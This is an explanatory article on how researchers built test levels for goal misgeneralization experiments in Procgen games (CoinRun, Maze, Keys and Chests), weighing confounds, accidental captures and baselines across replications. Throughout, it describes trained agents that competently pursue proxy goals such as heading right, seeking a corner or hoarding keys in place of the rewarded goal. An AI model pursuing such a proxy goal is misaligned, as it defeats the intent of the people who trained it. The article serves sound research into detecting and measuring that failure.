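# How test variants were built in the Procgen goal misgeneralization experiments

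## The games, the agents and the purpose of a test variant

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and learns over many attempts to earn more. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues presented what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations. They trained agents on simple video games in which two goals coincided. In one game, a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the course, so an agent aiming for the coin and an agent merely heading right would play alike. They then ran the trained agents on levels where the two goals required different behavior.

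How much experimenters can learn about an agent's goal from such an experiment depends on which feature they moved in the test levels and what else moved with it.

### Procgen and three of its games

The games come from Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced the set to measure how quickly agents learn and how well their skills carry over to new levels. In each game, a program generates the levels, choosing the layout, the artwork and the positions of objects. A single number, the seed, determines which level it generates. The code's documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, lists two settings, the lowest seed and the number of levels, that together determine which levels an agent can encounter. An experimenter can therefore choose test levels that do not overlap with the training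 levels.

All 16 games share one interface. At each step, the agent receives a 64 × 64 pixel color image and picks one of 15 actions, which stand for button combinations. Not every game needs all 15. In Maze, for example, many are redundant because the player only moves up, down, left or right.

CoinRun is a platform game. The player starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right, past saws, chasms and enemies that pace back and forth. The only reward is 10 for taking the coin. An episode, meaning one attempt at a level, ends when the player takes the coin or dies. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game before Procgen existed, and in that version an episode also ended after 1,000 steps. The generator varies the number and type of platform sections and the placement of crates and obstacles, but it always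 puts the coin at the far right.

In Maze, the player is a mouse looking for a single piece of cheese, which can be anywhere in the maze in the original game. The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. The generator lays them out with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects a set of points without forming a loop, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares.

Heist also takes place in a maze. The player has to steal a gem from behind a network of locks in up to three colors, and each lock opens with a key of the same color. The keys are scattered around the maze, and those the player has picked up appear in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist into a game they call Keys and Chests, which has no gem. The player earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key.

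The games differ in how much of a level the agent can see. Cobbe and colleagues describe a "memory" version of Procgen that restricts the view in Maze and Heist to a small patch around the player, so the ordinary versions of those games show the whole maze, including the cheese or keys, from the first step. In CoinRun, the agent may play much of a level before the coin appears. Cobbe and colleagues do not specify CoinRun's view, but the 2018 release centered the image on the player, and the Procgen documentation still lists a centered view as the general default, though Maze and Heist evidently do not follow it. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, also call CoinRun a side-scrolling game. A mouse that walks away from the cheese is not doing so because the cheese is off screen, although the cheese may be hard to make out in the largest mazes, where each square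 is less than three pixels wide.

### The agents

Langosco and colleagues trained their Procgen agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that alternates between letting the agent play and updating it. Each update makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and PPO limits how far any one update can shift the agent's behavior. Each agent is a neural network with a convolutional part, the usual design for processing images, which feeds two outputs called the actor and the critic. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates future reward, and training uses those estimates to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The critic isn't used to choose actions during play, so a test of where the agent goes tests only the actor.

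The network has no memory and receives only the current image. Cobbe and colleagues designed Procgen so that this makes little difference, and agents with memory score about the same in the default games. But the lack of memory matters when interpreting a test, because once a coin has scrolled out of the picture, nothing in the agent's input indicates that it existed. An agent that runs past the coin therefore has no record of it that could lead it to turn back.

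Langosco and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, using Procgen's "hard" setting, unless they state otherwise. The discount factor was 0.999, so a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by 0.999^*t*. According to the 2018 CoinRun paper, an optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A coin worth 10 points is therefore worth about 9.5 when it is 50 steps away and about 6.1 when it is 500 steps away. This gives the agent some incentive to finish quickly, but a short detour reduces its discounted reward very little.

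An agent trained on too few levels can memorize them and then fail on new ones. In experiments on the original CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with a similar convolutional network on level sets of different sizes. With 100 training levels, the agents solved 99.4% of those levels but only 66.6% of new ones. With 16,000, they solved 98.0% of the training levels and 97.8% of new ones. Across Procgen as a whole, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000, well beyond the range in which agents succeed by memorizing levels and fail on new ones.

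### Why new levels of the same game cannot reveal the goal

Experimenters usually train such an agent on levels generated from one set of seeds and test it on held-out levels generated from another. The same generator makes both sets, so they come from the same distribution, and the difference in score measures how far the agent has memorized its training levels instead of learning the game. The test works well for that purpose, but it can't show what goal the agent has learned, because each new CoinRun level has new platforms and enemies but still has the coin at the far right.

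*R* is the reward that the game gives, and *R′* is an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. In the original game, any run that earns *R* also earns *R′*, so an agent that has learned to pursue *R* and one that has learned to pursue *R′* will get the same score, however many held-out levels they are tested on. Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to work out an agent's reward from its behavior. If the behavior is optimal under two different rewards, watching more of it will not show which one the agent is pursuing. The observer needs a situation in which the optimal behavior is different for each reward.

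A test variant is meant to supply such situations. The game's reward defines the intended goal, which here is reaching the coin. A proxy goal is another goal that earns high reward in training because it coincides with the intended one, which here is reaching the right-hand end. Decorrelating the two goals means changing the levels so that the features that went together in training no longer do. A distinguishing level is one in which the two goals call for different behavior. A test variant rarely consists only of distinguishing levels. For example, if the experimenter places the coin at random, it will sometimes land near the right-hand end.

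In nearly all their Procgen experiments, Langosco and colleagues kept the test variant out of training. The agent first encountered it during testing and did not learn from it.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail on a test variant. In a capability failure, the agent dies, gets stuck or acts aimlessly, so its behavior shows no goal. Their conference slides illustrate this with a CoinRun agent whose images they corrupted by changing the contrast. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to be pursuing something else. A low score alone doesn't show which failure occurred, since an agent that falls into a chasm and one that runs past the coin both earn zero.

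They also define the distinction formally by comparing two explanations of a run τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. One explanation treats the player as an agent pursuing some reward. The other treats it as a "device", a fixed rule for turning observations into actions without a goal. The run's probability under the agent explanation, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ), is a weighted average over many candidate rewards, and its probability under the device explanation, *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ), is a weighted average over many candidate devices. Goal misgeneralization then means that test reward is low and, on average, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ).

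Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on scripted runs in a 20 × 20 grid. Some runs took the shortest path to the goal's former location, ignoring its current one. The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that these runs were goal-directed, the same as for runs to the true goal. It gave 0.07 for runs that moved at random unless they reached a memorized path. The definition sorts these cases correctly, but they were designed to be clear, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. They did not carry it out for the Procgen games, where they judged whether an agent had a goal, and which one, by where it went in the test levels.

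Goal misgeneralization can arise, they argue, only under two conditions:

1. The training levels are diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of actions, and a change in the levels produces a capability failure.
2. Some proxy goal goes along with the reward in training and comes apart from it at test.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since an agent could be trained under both and still learn to go for the coin. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the outcome depends mostly on what is easier for the network and training method to learn. A proxy is likely to have the advantage when it rests on simpler features than the intended goal or is satisfied more often along the way. Procgen's generator supplies the diversity, but the experimenters have to build the divergence between proxy and reward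 themselves.

### Which outcomes are informative

With two possible places for the coin and two places the agent may go, CoinRun gives four combinations.

| | Agent goes to the coin | Agent goes to the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin at the end** | Reward 10; fits both goals | The same run: reward 10, fits both goals |
| **Coin elsewhere** | Reward 10; fits the intended goal, unless the coin lay on the way | Reward 0; fits the proxy goal |

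The top row is the original game, where both cells describe the same event. Only the bottom row can separate the goals, and one of its outcomes gives better evidence than the other. An agent that picks up a relocated coin may have gone there for it, or may have run into it on the way to the end. A count of coins collected includes these chance captures along with the deliberate ones. An agent that leaves the coin and finishes at the end gives better evidence, provided the coin was reachable and in view. The table leaves out runs in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

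Shah and colleagues, from whom Langosco and colleagues took the term "goal misgeneralization", provide an example of the bottom right cell. For their site *Goal Misgeneralization*, they also modified CoinRun so that the coin could be away from the end of the level. The page *CoinRun videos* shows randomly selected runs of an agent trained with the coin only at the end. The agent goes to the end of the level, dodging monsters and obstacles as it did before, and the episode eventually times out with zero reward. The dodging matters as much as the zero reward, because without it the run could be mistaken for a capability failure.

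Even this cell does not fully identify the agent's goal. Moving the coin separates it from the right-hand end, but other features, including a tall wall, stay there. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that an agent heading for the wall would produce the same run as one heading right. They argue that demonstrating goal misgeneralization requires only that some plausible proxy explain the behavior. Identifying which proxy takes further tests that separate the remaining features too.

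Langosco and colleagues made training and test differ by changing the test levels, the training levels, or both. For CoinRun, they trained on the original game and placed the coin at a random accessible spot in the test levels. For Maze, they changed the training levels, fixing the cheese in the upper right corner, and tested on the ordinary game, where the cheese is placed at random. For Keys and Chests, they set the object counts in both, with more chests than keys in training and more keys than chests at test.

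The choice affects what else may differ between training and test. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each Procgen game are solvable, which should also hold for a test on the original Maze. Procgen's own generator never produces a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along, so the experimenters had to make sure for themselves that the player could reach the coin.

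## Moving the coin and the cheese

In the CoinRun experiment and the first Maze experiment, the rewarded object was always in the same place during training and could be almost anywhere during testing. But moving the object also changes how far away it is, what is in front of it and when the agent first sees it, all of which can affect how often the agent reaches it.

### Where the coin can appear

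For the test levels, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin from its usual place by the right-hand wall to a "random (accessible) location". Their paper does not describe the placement rule any further. The program may have chosen among all accessible spots with equal probability, or it may have chosen a distance along the level first and then a height. "Accessible" could mean only that the coin was not buried in solid ground, or that a player could reach it alive. The paper also does not state how close to its old position the coin could land, so it does not establish what share of the test levels were distinguishing levels. The researchers released the modified games in a public code repository, procgenAISC.

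The rule for placing the coin partly determines the score. An agent that simply runs right will touch many of the coins if most lie on the ground, but miss many if most lie on high ledges.

Shah and colleagues describe their own rule more fully in the appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization*. They chose the coin's horizontal position at random, as a percentage of the level's length, in steps of 10% from a range that ended at the right-hand edge. They then dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. A range covering the whole level would have 11 positions. One of these is the coin's old position, so about one level in eleven would not separate the two goals. Another is the left-hand edge, where the player starts. Shah and colleagues do not mention checking that the player could reach the place where the coin landed.

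### Where the cheese can appear

Langosco and colleagues credit the idea for their Maze experiment to a 2020 AI Alignment Forum post by alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, *Towards an empirical investigation of inner alignment*. Inner alignment concerns whether a trained system pursues the objective used to train it. Langosco and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues as perhaps one of the first works to distinguish explicitly between a failure of inner alignment and a loss of skill.

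In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The agent still had to find its way through a new maze each time, but it could earn full reward while ignoring the cheese. In the ordinary game, where the cheese is placed at random, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues describe this result and give the average reward, but they don't report how many mazes ended at the cheese and how many at the corner.

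### What else changes in CoinRun

A relocated coin is usually closer to the start than it was in training, with fewer hazards in front of it. Suppose an agent dies on 10% of its runs to the right-hand end and the danger is spread evenly along the way. If the coin is equally likely to be at any distance, an agent heading for it would die on about 5% of runs before reaching it. A longer or more dangerous route therefore cannot explain why agents miss so many relocated coins.

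The last few steps to a relocated coin can be harder, though, even when a competent player could reach it. In training, the agent could always reach the coin by continuing to the right. A relocated coin may require it to stop on a ledge, jump straight up or turn back to the left, and training never rewarded those movements as a way of reaching a coin.

Moving the coin also changes when the agent can see it. A relocated coin scrolls into view partway through the run and out again if the player runs on, and the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory of it afterwards. Forgetting cannot fully explain why agents leave the coin behind, however. Shah and colleagues trained their agent with a different method, V-MPO, and gave its network a memory component, but *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that it also typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level and went on to the end.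 In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiment and show an agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is still visible behind it, so this agent would have needed no memory to go back.

Moving the coin also changes its surroundings, and Langosco and colleagues raise the possibility that the network doesn't recognize a coin in an unfamiliar setting. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the project, contains some evidence about this. Using tools from *Understanding RL Vision*, they looked for features, meaning patterns of activity inside the network, and collected the images that activated each feature most strongly. In ordinary levels, one feature clearly responded to coins. In levels with relocated coins, several features had coins in their images, in some cases alongside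 saws or colored ground. Jbkjr and Langosco call the results "somewhat inconclusive" but conclude that the network's detection of coins seems to depend on context.

This analysis had its own confound. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote *Understanding RL Vision*, pointed out in a comment on the post that the analyzed network was trained on the original CoinRun, while the levels with relocated coins came from Procgen's slightly different version, so the images differed from the training images in more than the coin's position. Hilton's objection concerned the study of the network's features. He did not dispute the behavioral result, and wrote that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

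An agent that has learned to go for coins could in principle still run past this one if its network doesn't recognize it. Its run would look the same as that of an agent heading for the end of the level.

Moving the coin also changes when the episode ends. In training, the episode ended as soon as the agent took the coin by the wall, so the agent had almost no experience of standing at the wall with nothing left to collect. At test, an agent that has missed the coin reaches the wall and the game continues. Armstrong and colleagues observed an agent that kept jumping up and down at the wall. The jumping is much weaker evidence about the agent's goal than its arrival at the wall, because training did little to shape what it does there.

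Ending the episode at the coin also affects which hazards matter. Armstrong and colleagues describe a level with monsters near the coin, where their standard agent stayed stuck on the left. A second agent, which they had trained further to go for coins, jumped straight to the coin and ended the episode before the monsters reached it. The same level was harder for the agent with the proxy goal because it had to get past monsters beyond the coin to reach the right-hand end.

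### What else changes in Maze

Maze has fewer of these complications. The mouse cannot fall into a chasm or run into an enemy. The whole maze, including the cheese, stays in view, so an agent without memory is at no disadvantage.

The two goals also require different behavior for longer in Maze than in CoinRun. In CoinRun, both goals usually require moving right until the coin is close, so the agent's behavior can distinguish them only during a few steps near the coin and afterwards. In Maze, the direct routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start out the same and then split at what later analysts call the decision square. A mouse that turns toward the corner there may walk a long way in the wrong direction with the cheese in full view.

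Moving the cheese also changes its surroundings. In training, the cheese was always in a corner, bounded by the maze's outer edge, but at test it may be in a corridor or at a dead end. As in CoinRun, reaching the cheese's old position no longer ends the episode.

The agent's skill is also hard to judge. When the mouse reaches the upper right corner of new mazes, it shows that it can find a route to that corner, but not that it can find a route to any other square, which training never required. A mouse that could detect the cheese but couldn't work out a route to an arbitrary square might still go to the corner, the only place it has learned to reach. Langosco and colleagues would classify this run as goal misgeneralization because the mouse moves competently toward the wrong place, even though the run doesn't show that the mouse could have reached the cheese.

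### Coins and cheese collected by accident

jbkjr and Langosco state plainly that their CoinRun agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, although it often missed it and continued to the end. Later summaries tend to leave out the accidents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for instance, describes an agent that ignores the relocated coin and goes to the end "regardless". In the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent of this kind collected more than half of the coins.

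Accidental captures are common in CoinRun because the agent has to cross the whole level to reach the right-hand end. It passes every relocated coin unless it dies or gets stuck first, and it will probably touch a coin that lies on a platform it crosses. Touching the coin also ends the episode, so if this happens halfway along, nobody sees whether the agent would have gone on to the wall.

In Maze, how often the mouse passes over the cheese on its way to the corner depends on the size of the maze. Suppose the mouse starts in the bottom left corner, heads for the top right and is equally likely to find the cheese on any open square except its starting square. In a 3 × 3 maze, the route takes at least four moves and there are at most eight other squares, so the mouse will pass over the cheese at least half the time. In a 25 × 25 maze, the route takes at least 48 moves and there are at most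 624 other squares, so the minimum is about 8%. The true rates are higher because walls take up some of the squares and routes wind. Small mazes are therefore poor tests of the agent's goal, even when the cheese is away from the corner.

A capture rate is hard to interpret without comparing it to the rate for an agent that ignores the object. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues estimated this baseline by measuring how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. They compared the baseline with the rate of goal misgeneralization, which they defined as the share of test runs in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level.

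Even the agent trained only with coins at the end had a lower rate of goal misgeneralization than the baseline, meaning that it missed visible coins somewhat less often than an agent that ignored them completely would have. This result does not quite fit the paper's statement that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely". The paper shows the size of the gap only in a graph.

One explanation is that the visible coin attracted the agent slightly. For example, the network might have become a little more likely to jump when a coin was near, without making a long detour to reach it.

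Another possible explanation is that the researchers counted runs differently for the baseline. An agent that dies before reaching the coin has missed it, but the run does not count as goal misgeneralization because the agent has not reached the end. If the invisible-coin baseline included every run that missed the coin, deaths alone would have pushed it above the trained agent's rate. The paper does not explain whether the baseline included runs that ended in death.

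The published death rates do not settle the matter either. The paper measures capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, on the training levels, where the coin is typically at the end. The 2021 post describes the same comparison with all the agents running in the test environment. If the paper's description is correct, the two failure rates come from different levels, so subtracting both from 100% does not give the share of relocated coins that the agent collected.

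Shah and colleagues used an invisible coin in a way that avoids most of this difficulty. They took an agent that had always found the coin at the end of the level and compared its average reward when the coin was visible and when it was invisible. An agent that dies before reaching the coin misses the same reward in both conditions. The average rewards were nearly identical, and *Goal Misgeneralization* concludes that the agent earned them by hitting the coin by chance on its way to the end. The figures are averages over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

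This is better evidence than the graph in the original paper because the comparison changes only what the agent can see. It makes a strong attraction to the coin unlikely in the original agent, but it does not prove that agent was equally indifferent, since the training method, the network and the placement rule all differed. The small gap in the original experiment may well have come from how the researchers counted deaths.

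Brown and Young (2026) dealt with accidental captures differently in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They placed two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each pair. They also recorded how often it reached neither within 200 steps. The agent can still reach an object by accident, but if the generator places both objects by the same rule, accidents should favor neither. The original cheese test lacks this symmetry because it compares a fixed corner with an object whose position changes.

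### A scripted player as the baseline

Armstrong and colleagues trained their standard agent on as many levels and for as many steps as Langosco and colleagues had. They then tested it on 50,000 different levels with the coin in random positions. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them.

For comparison, they wrote a script that chooses at random among three actions: move right, jump right, and move right while pressing down. The script does not use the picture, so it cannot aim for the coin. It collected 55.50% of the coins, 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent.

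The choice of test levels is very unlikely to explain the difference. For a capture rate *p* measured on *n* levels, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.22 percentage points for the trained agent. Armstrong and colleagues do not state how many levels they used for the script. If they used 50,000 again, the standard error of the difference is about 0.31 points, and the observed difference is almost 12 times that. The difference would fall within the usual 95% margin only if they had run the script on fewer than about 730 levels.

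That calculation accounts only for chance differences among the levels. Another agent trained the same way from a different random seed might collect a few percent more or fewer coins. Langosco and colleagues found consistent behavior across ten random seeds, but agents that all head right can still differ in how many coins they touch. Armstrong and colleagues give one figure for their standard agent, so part of the 3.63 points could be specific to that agent.

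Their own explanation is that the trained agent may simply be better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. To collect a relocated coin, a player must first survive as far as the coin and then touch it:

capture rate = share of levels in which the player gets as far as the coin × share of those in which it touches the coin

If the trained agent and the script were equally likely to touch a coin once they got as far as its position, the agent would need to get there only about 6.5% more often to account for the difference. For example, if the script got that far in 80% of levels, the agent would need to do so in about 85%. A network that has learned to avoid hazards over 200 million training steps could easily outperform random jumping by that much.

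The trained agent may get as far as the coin much more often than the script does. It would then have to touch a smaller share of the coins it passes, which is possible because the script's random jumps carry it through parts of the picture that a player that jumps less would avoid. For example, with invented figures, a script that gets as far as the coin in 70% of levels and touches it in 79% of those would collect 55% of the coins. An agent that gets that far in 95% of levels and touches the coin in 62% of those would collect 59%. The difference of 3.63 points is compatible with an agent that is drawn to the coin, one that ignores it, or one that tends to avoid it.

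Besides measuring the score, Armstrong and colleagues watched the standard agent and saw it move past the coin and continue to the right. In one example, the agent jumped at the wall with the coin in view. This supports their reading more directly than the capture rate does, although a single example can't establish how often this happened.

The script shows roughly how many coins a player can collect by moving right without looking. It is easy to reproduce, but it differs from the trained agent in how well it survives and which route it takes. The invisible coin is the better control for testing whether the agent responds to the coin, because the same agent can play with the coin visible and invisible, which keeps its skill and habits the same.

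The published scores are not directly comparable either. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in the original paper. They report that one of the original researchers considered the new scoring method reasonable and confirmed that the earlier work had used a different baseline. They also include deaths and runs that got stuck in the 40.87% of levels where the standard agent collected no coin, whereas the original rate of goal misgeneralization covers only runs that reached the end.

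### The commercial remedy

Armstrong and colleagues mainly wanted to test a remedy, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). Two of the researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, list Aligned AI Limited, the company behind ACE, as their affiliation, so they had a commercial interest in its success. ACE is proprietary, and the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not the algorithm itself, so an outside researcher cannot repeat the test from the paper alone.

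ACE first collected images from 50 test levels without receiving any reward. It compared these images with ones from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for taking the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at an example of each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the test environment with the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and optimized the average of the two candidates.

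| Player | Coins collected | Difference from the script |
|---|---|---|
| Script moving right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, because 16.20 is more than four times 3.63. That ratio depends on the assumption that each agent would collect coins by accident at the same rate as the script. The standard agent may survive longer than the script, so its rate of accidental captures could be higher than 55.50%. If it were 59%, the same calculation would give about a hundredfold improvement. The difference in coins collected, 12.57 points, does not depend on the baseline.

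Some of those points could come from practice, since the ACE agent trained in the test environment and the standard agent did not. But the researchers also show the ACE agent turning back for the coin in the level where the standard agent stayed at the wall. This is much harder to explain by better survival, and it suggests that the extra training changed where the agent was heading.

Even the ACE agent missed 28.30% of the coins. It may have died on the way, the extra training may have been too short, or some coins may have been out of reach. Armstrong and colleagues say only that they randomized the coin's position, and they do not report how many coins a very good player could have collected. Without that figure, it is hard to judge how many of the standard agent's misses came from its goal and how many from the levels.

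### Which goals remain possible

A low score on relocated objects is more informative when the experimenters also measure what the agent did achieve. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes two such checks. The first is the agent's performance on non-distinguishing levels, where a capable agent should do well whichever goal it has. The second is its score on the proxy goal, which should stay high if the agent is capably pursuing that goal. The original CoinRun experiment comes close to including both, because Langosco and colleagues measured failures on the training levels and counted how often the agent reached the right-hand end. A count of coins collected, such as the one Armstrong and colleagues used, provides neither check by itself.

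The CoinRun results are good evidence that the agents were not heading for the coin. The agents got past obstacles that would stop a clumsy player and reached the end of new levels, but they left visible coins behind. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, the reward was almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. The Maze result suggests the same about the cheese and avoids the problem of objects scrolling out of view, but it has no baseline for how often an agent would reach the cheese by accident.

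It is less clear what the agents were heading for. In the 2022 ICML version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues wrote that the CoinRun result "demonstrates" that the agent had learned to move right. They changed the word to "suggests" in a later version. Their description of the proxies also changed. In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco wrote that both agents had learned a simple rule about actions, such as "move right". One commenter, adamShimi, objected that finding the upper right corner of a maze is considerably more complex than always moving right. The later paper calls the CoinRun proxy a direction and the Maze proxy a location.

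In CoinRun, the tall wall stays at the right-hand end wherever the coin is placed, so moving the coin could not show whether an agent was moving right or looking for the wall. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues had to change the wall and let the agent pass through it.

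## Reversing the ratio of keys to chests

In the original CoinRun, an agent can earn full reward without responding to the coin. In Keys and Chests, the agent needs keys to open chests, so it has to seek them out even if it has learned the intended goal. The experiment tests whether it keeps collecting keys when it already has enough.

### Barnett's proposal and the adapted game

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the goal misgeneralization paper, credits the idea to Matthew Barnett's 2019 AI Alignment Forum post, *A simple environment for showing mesa misalignment*. Mesa misalignment is a kind of inner alignment failure.

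Barnett described a maze-like grid containing keys and chests. An agent that steps on a key adds it to an inventory, which has no size limit. Stepping on a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Any key fits any chest, and the agent earns reward only for opening chests. An agent without a key can walk over a chest, but nothing happens.

In Barnett's training levels, chests would greatly outnumber keys. The agent would nearly always run into a chest on its way to the next key, so it could score well just by gathering keys. In the test levels, keys would greatly outnumber chests, and an agent that had learned to gather keys would keep gathering them and open few chests. Barnett compared this to the human craving for calories, which was useful when food was scarce but can do harm now that it is plentiful.

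One commenter thought the experiment would be less likely to work if the agent could see the whole maze. Such an agent could more easily learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which would also earn full reward in the test levels. The commenter expected a stronger effect in an agent that had memory and saw only a 5 × 5 patch around itself. Koch and colleagues seem to have run the version the commenter considered less promising, since their agent had no memory and ordinary Heist shows the whole maze.

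The keys-and-chests game follows Barnett's rules. The training levels contain twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels contain twice as many keys as chests.

### When a key stops being useful

Koch and colleagues give these ratios but not the number of objects in a level. Suppose, for example, that a training level has 3 keys and 6 chests, and a test level has 6 keys and 3 chests. The agent can open 3 chests in either level, the smaller of the two counts.

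| Level | Keys | Chests | Most chests the agent can open | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 chests |
| Test, counts swapped | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 keys |
| Test, smaller level | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 keys |

Another key is useful only while the agent holds fewer keys than there are unopened chests. This is always the case in training. In a level with *K* keys and 2*K* chests, an agent that has opened *n* chests holds at most *K* − *n* keys, and 2*K* − *n* chests remain. An agent pursuing the intended goal therefore never has a reason to skip a key in training. In the test level with 6 keys and 3 chests, picking up keys serves both goals until the agent has picked up three. Further keys do not increase the reward.

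Koch and colleagues call this kind of proxy an instrumental goal, because collecting keys is a means of opening chests. Unlike the proxies in CoinRun and the first Maze experiment, it is imperfect even in training. An agent that pursued only keys would have no reason to look for a chest after picking up the last key, so it would often leave that key unused. An agent that scores well in training has therefore probably learned something about chests too. They allow for this by describing the learned goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests".

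Langosco and colleagues suggest the agent may have learned this proxy because it is less sparse than the intended goal, meaning the agent achieves it more often. Under the rules, an agent always picks up at least as many keys as it opens chests. A skilled agent in a training level would do both equally often, so the difference probably matters most early in training, when an unskilled agent picks up keys and never uses them.

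Reversing the ratio of keys to chests avoids some of the confounds of moving a coin or a piece of cheese, because neither keys nor chests had a fixed place in training. But the reversal changes how many of each object the agent sees, how far it has to walk to a chest, and how many keys it can accumulate. It may also change the highest possible score.

### The cost of a detour

Langosco and colleagues point out that collecting all the keys first brings no extra reward and lowers the agent's discounted return, but the reduction can be very small. With the agent's discount factor of 0.999, a 40-step delay reduces a reward by about 4% (0.999^40 ≈ 0.961). If the agent makes a 40-step detour for spare keys before opening the last of three chests, only that chest's reward is delayed, so the total discounted return falls by little more than 1%.

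If the agent skips a key it needs, it loses the whole reward for a chest. Suppose an agent with the intended goal can't tell whether another key will be useful. If it can already open one chest, a 40-step detour for the key is worthwhile on average when the key has more than about a 4% chance of opening an additional chest. If it can already open three, the detour delays all three rewards, and the chance has to be above about 12%. The agent can see the whole maze, so in principle it could count the keys and chests to find out whether it needs another key. But it never had to count them in training, where every key was useful.

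Picking up spare keys is therefore weak evidence of a wrong goal if the agent still opens all the chests. An agent whose goal is to open chests could easily be inefficient by a few percent. The evidence is much stronger if the agent ends the episode with unused keys and unopened chests, because it misses all the reward from those chests.

### What the agents did

In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. In 2021, Koch and colleagues wrote that it "more highly values" collecting keys than opening chests. In the 2022 version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues wrote instead that it "routinely prioritizes" collecting all the keys, which is closer to what they observed.

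Keys are so common that an agent heading for a chest will pick up some by accident, so detours are better evidence that it seeks them out than a count of keys collected. Koch and colleagues report that the agent went "out of its way" to collect keys, but not how long the detours were or how often it made them.

Koch and colleagues also report that the average return was much lower in the test levels than in the training levels. This could be the best evidence in the experiment. If the counts were swapped, as in the example with 3 and 6, the highest possible reward would be the same in both sets of levels, and a few detours would reduce the discounted return by only a few percent. A large drop would then mean that the agent often left chests unopened.

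The test levels may not have exactly swapped the numbers of keys and chests. If they had 4 keys and 2 chests, even a perfect player would earn a third less than in a training level with 3 keys and 6 chests. Without the counts, readers can't tell how much of the drop in reward came from the agent's behavior and how much from the levels.

Several other measurements would help:

- the number of chests still unopened at the end of an episode, and the number of keys the agent was holding then
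- the number of keys it collected after it already had enough for the remaining chests
- the time limit, since an agent that collects all the keys first may run out of time before it reaches the chests

The paper gives none of these, nor does it give separate results for agents trained from different random seeds.

### Key icons in the corner

The agent also occasionally tried to collect keys it already had. Koch and colleagues saw it spend the rest of some episodes trying to reach the icons for these keys in the inventory display, in the top right corner, while chests remained unopened.

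Reversing the ratio makes this more likely. In training, a capable agent soon finds a chest for each key, so few icons appear and they do not stay long. In a test level with six keys and three chests, up to six icons can be on the screen at once, and three will remain if the agent collects every key and opens every chest.

An agent drawn to the icons is unlikely to be heading for a chest, so the episodes give some support to the idea that the agent seeks keys. They also show that the network sometimes fails to distinguish a key in the maze from a picture of one in the inventory. This perceptual mistake lowers the score, as a wrong goal would, and an agent that sought keys only to open chests could make it too. Koch and colleagues do not report how much of the drop in return came from these episodes.

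Hiding the inventory might leave the agent with no indication that it is holding a key, since it has no memory. A better control would replace the icons in both the training and test levels with something that does not look like a key, such as a bar that grows with each key collected. If the agent still collected spare keys but no longer went to the corner, the icons would explain the trips to the corner but not the over-collecting.

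### Other explanations for the extra keys

Koch and colleagues describe the agent as having a goal of collecting keys. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they say a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. They do not assume that the network explicitly represents the goal. An alternative explanation therefore matters only if it predicts different behavior in some level.

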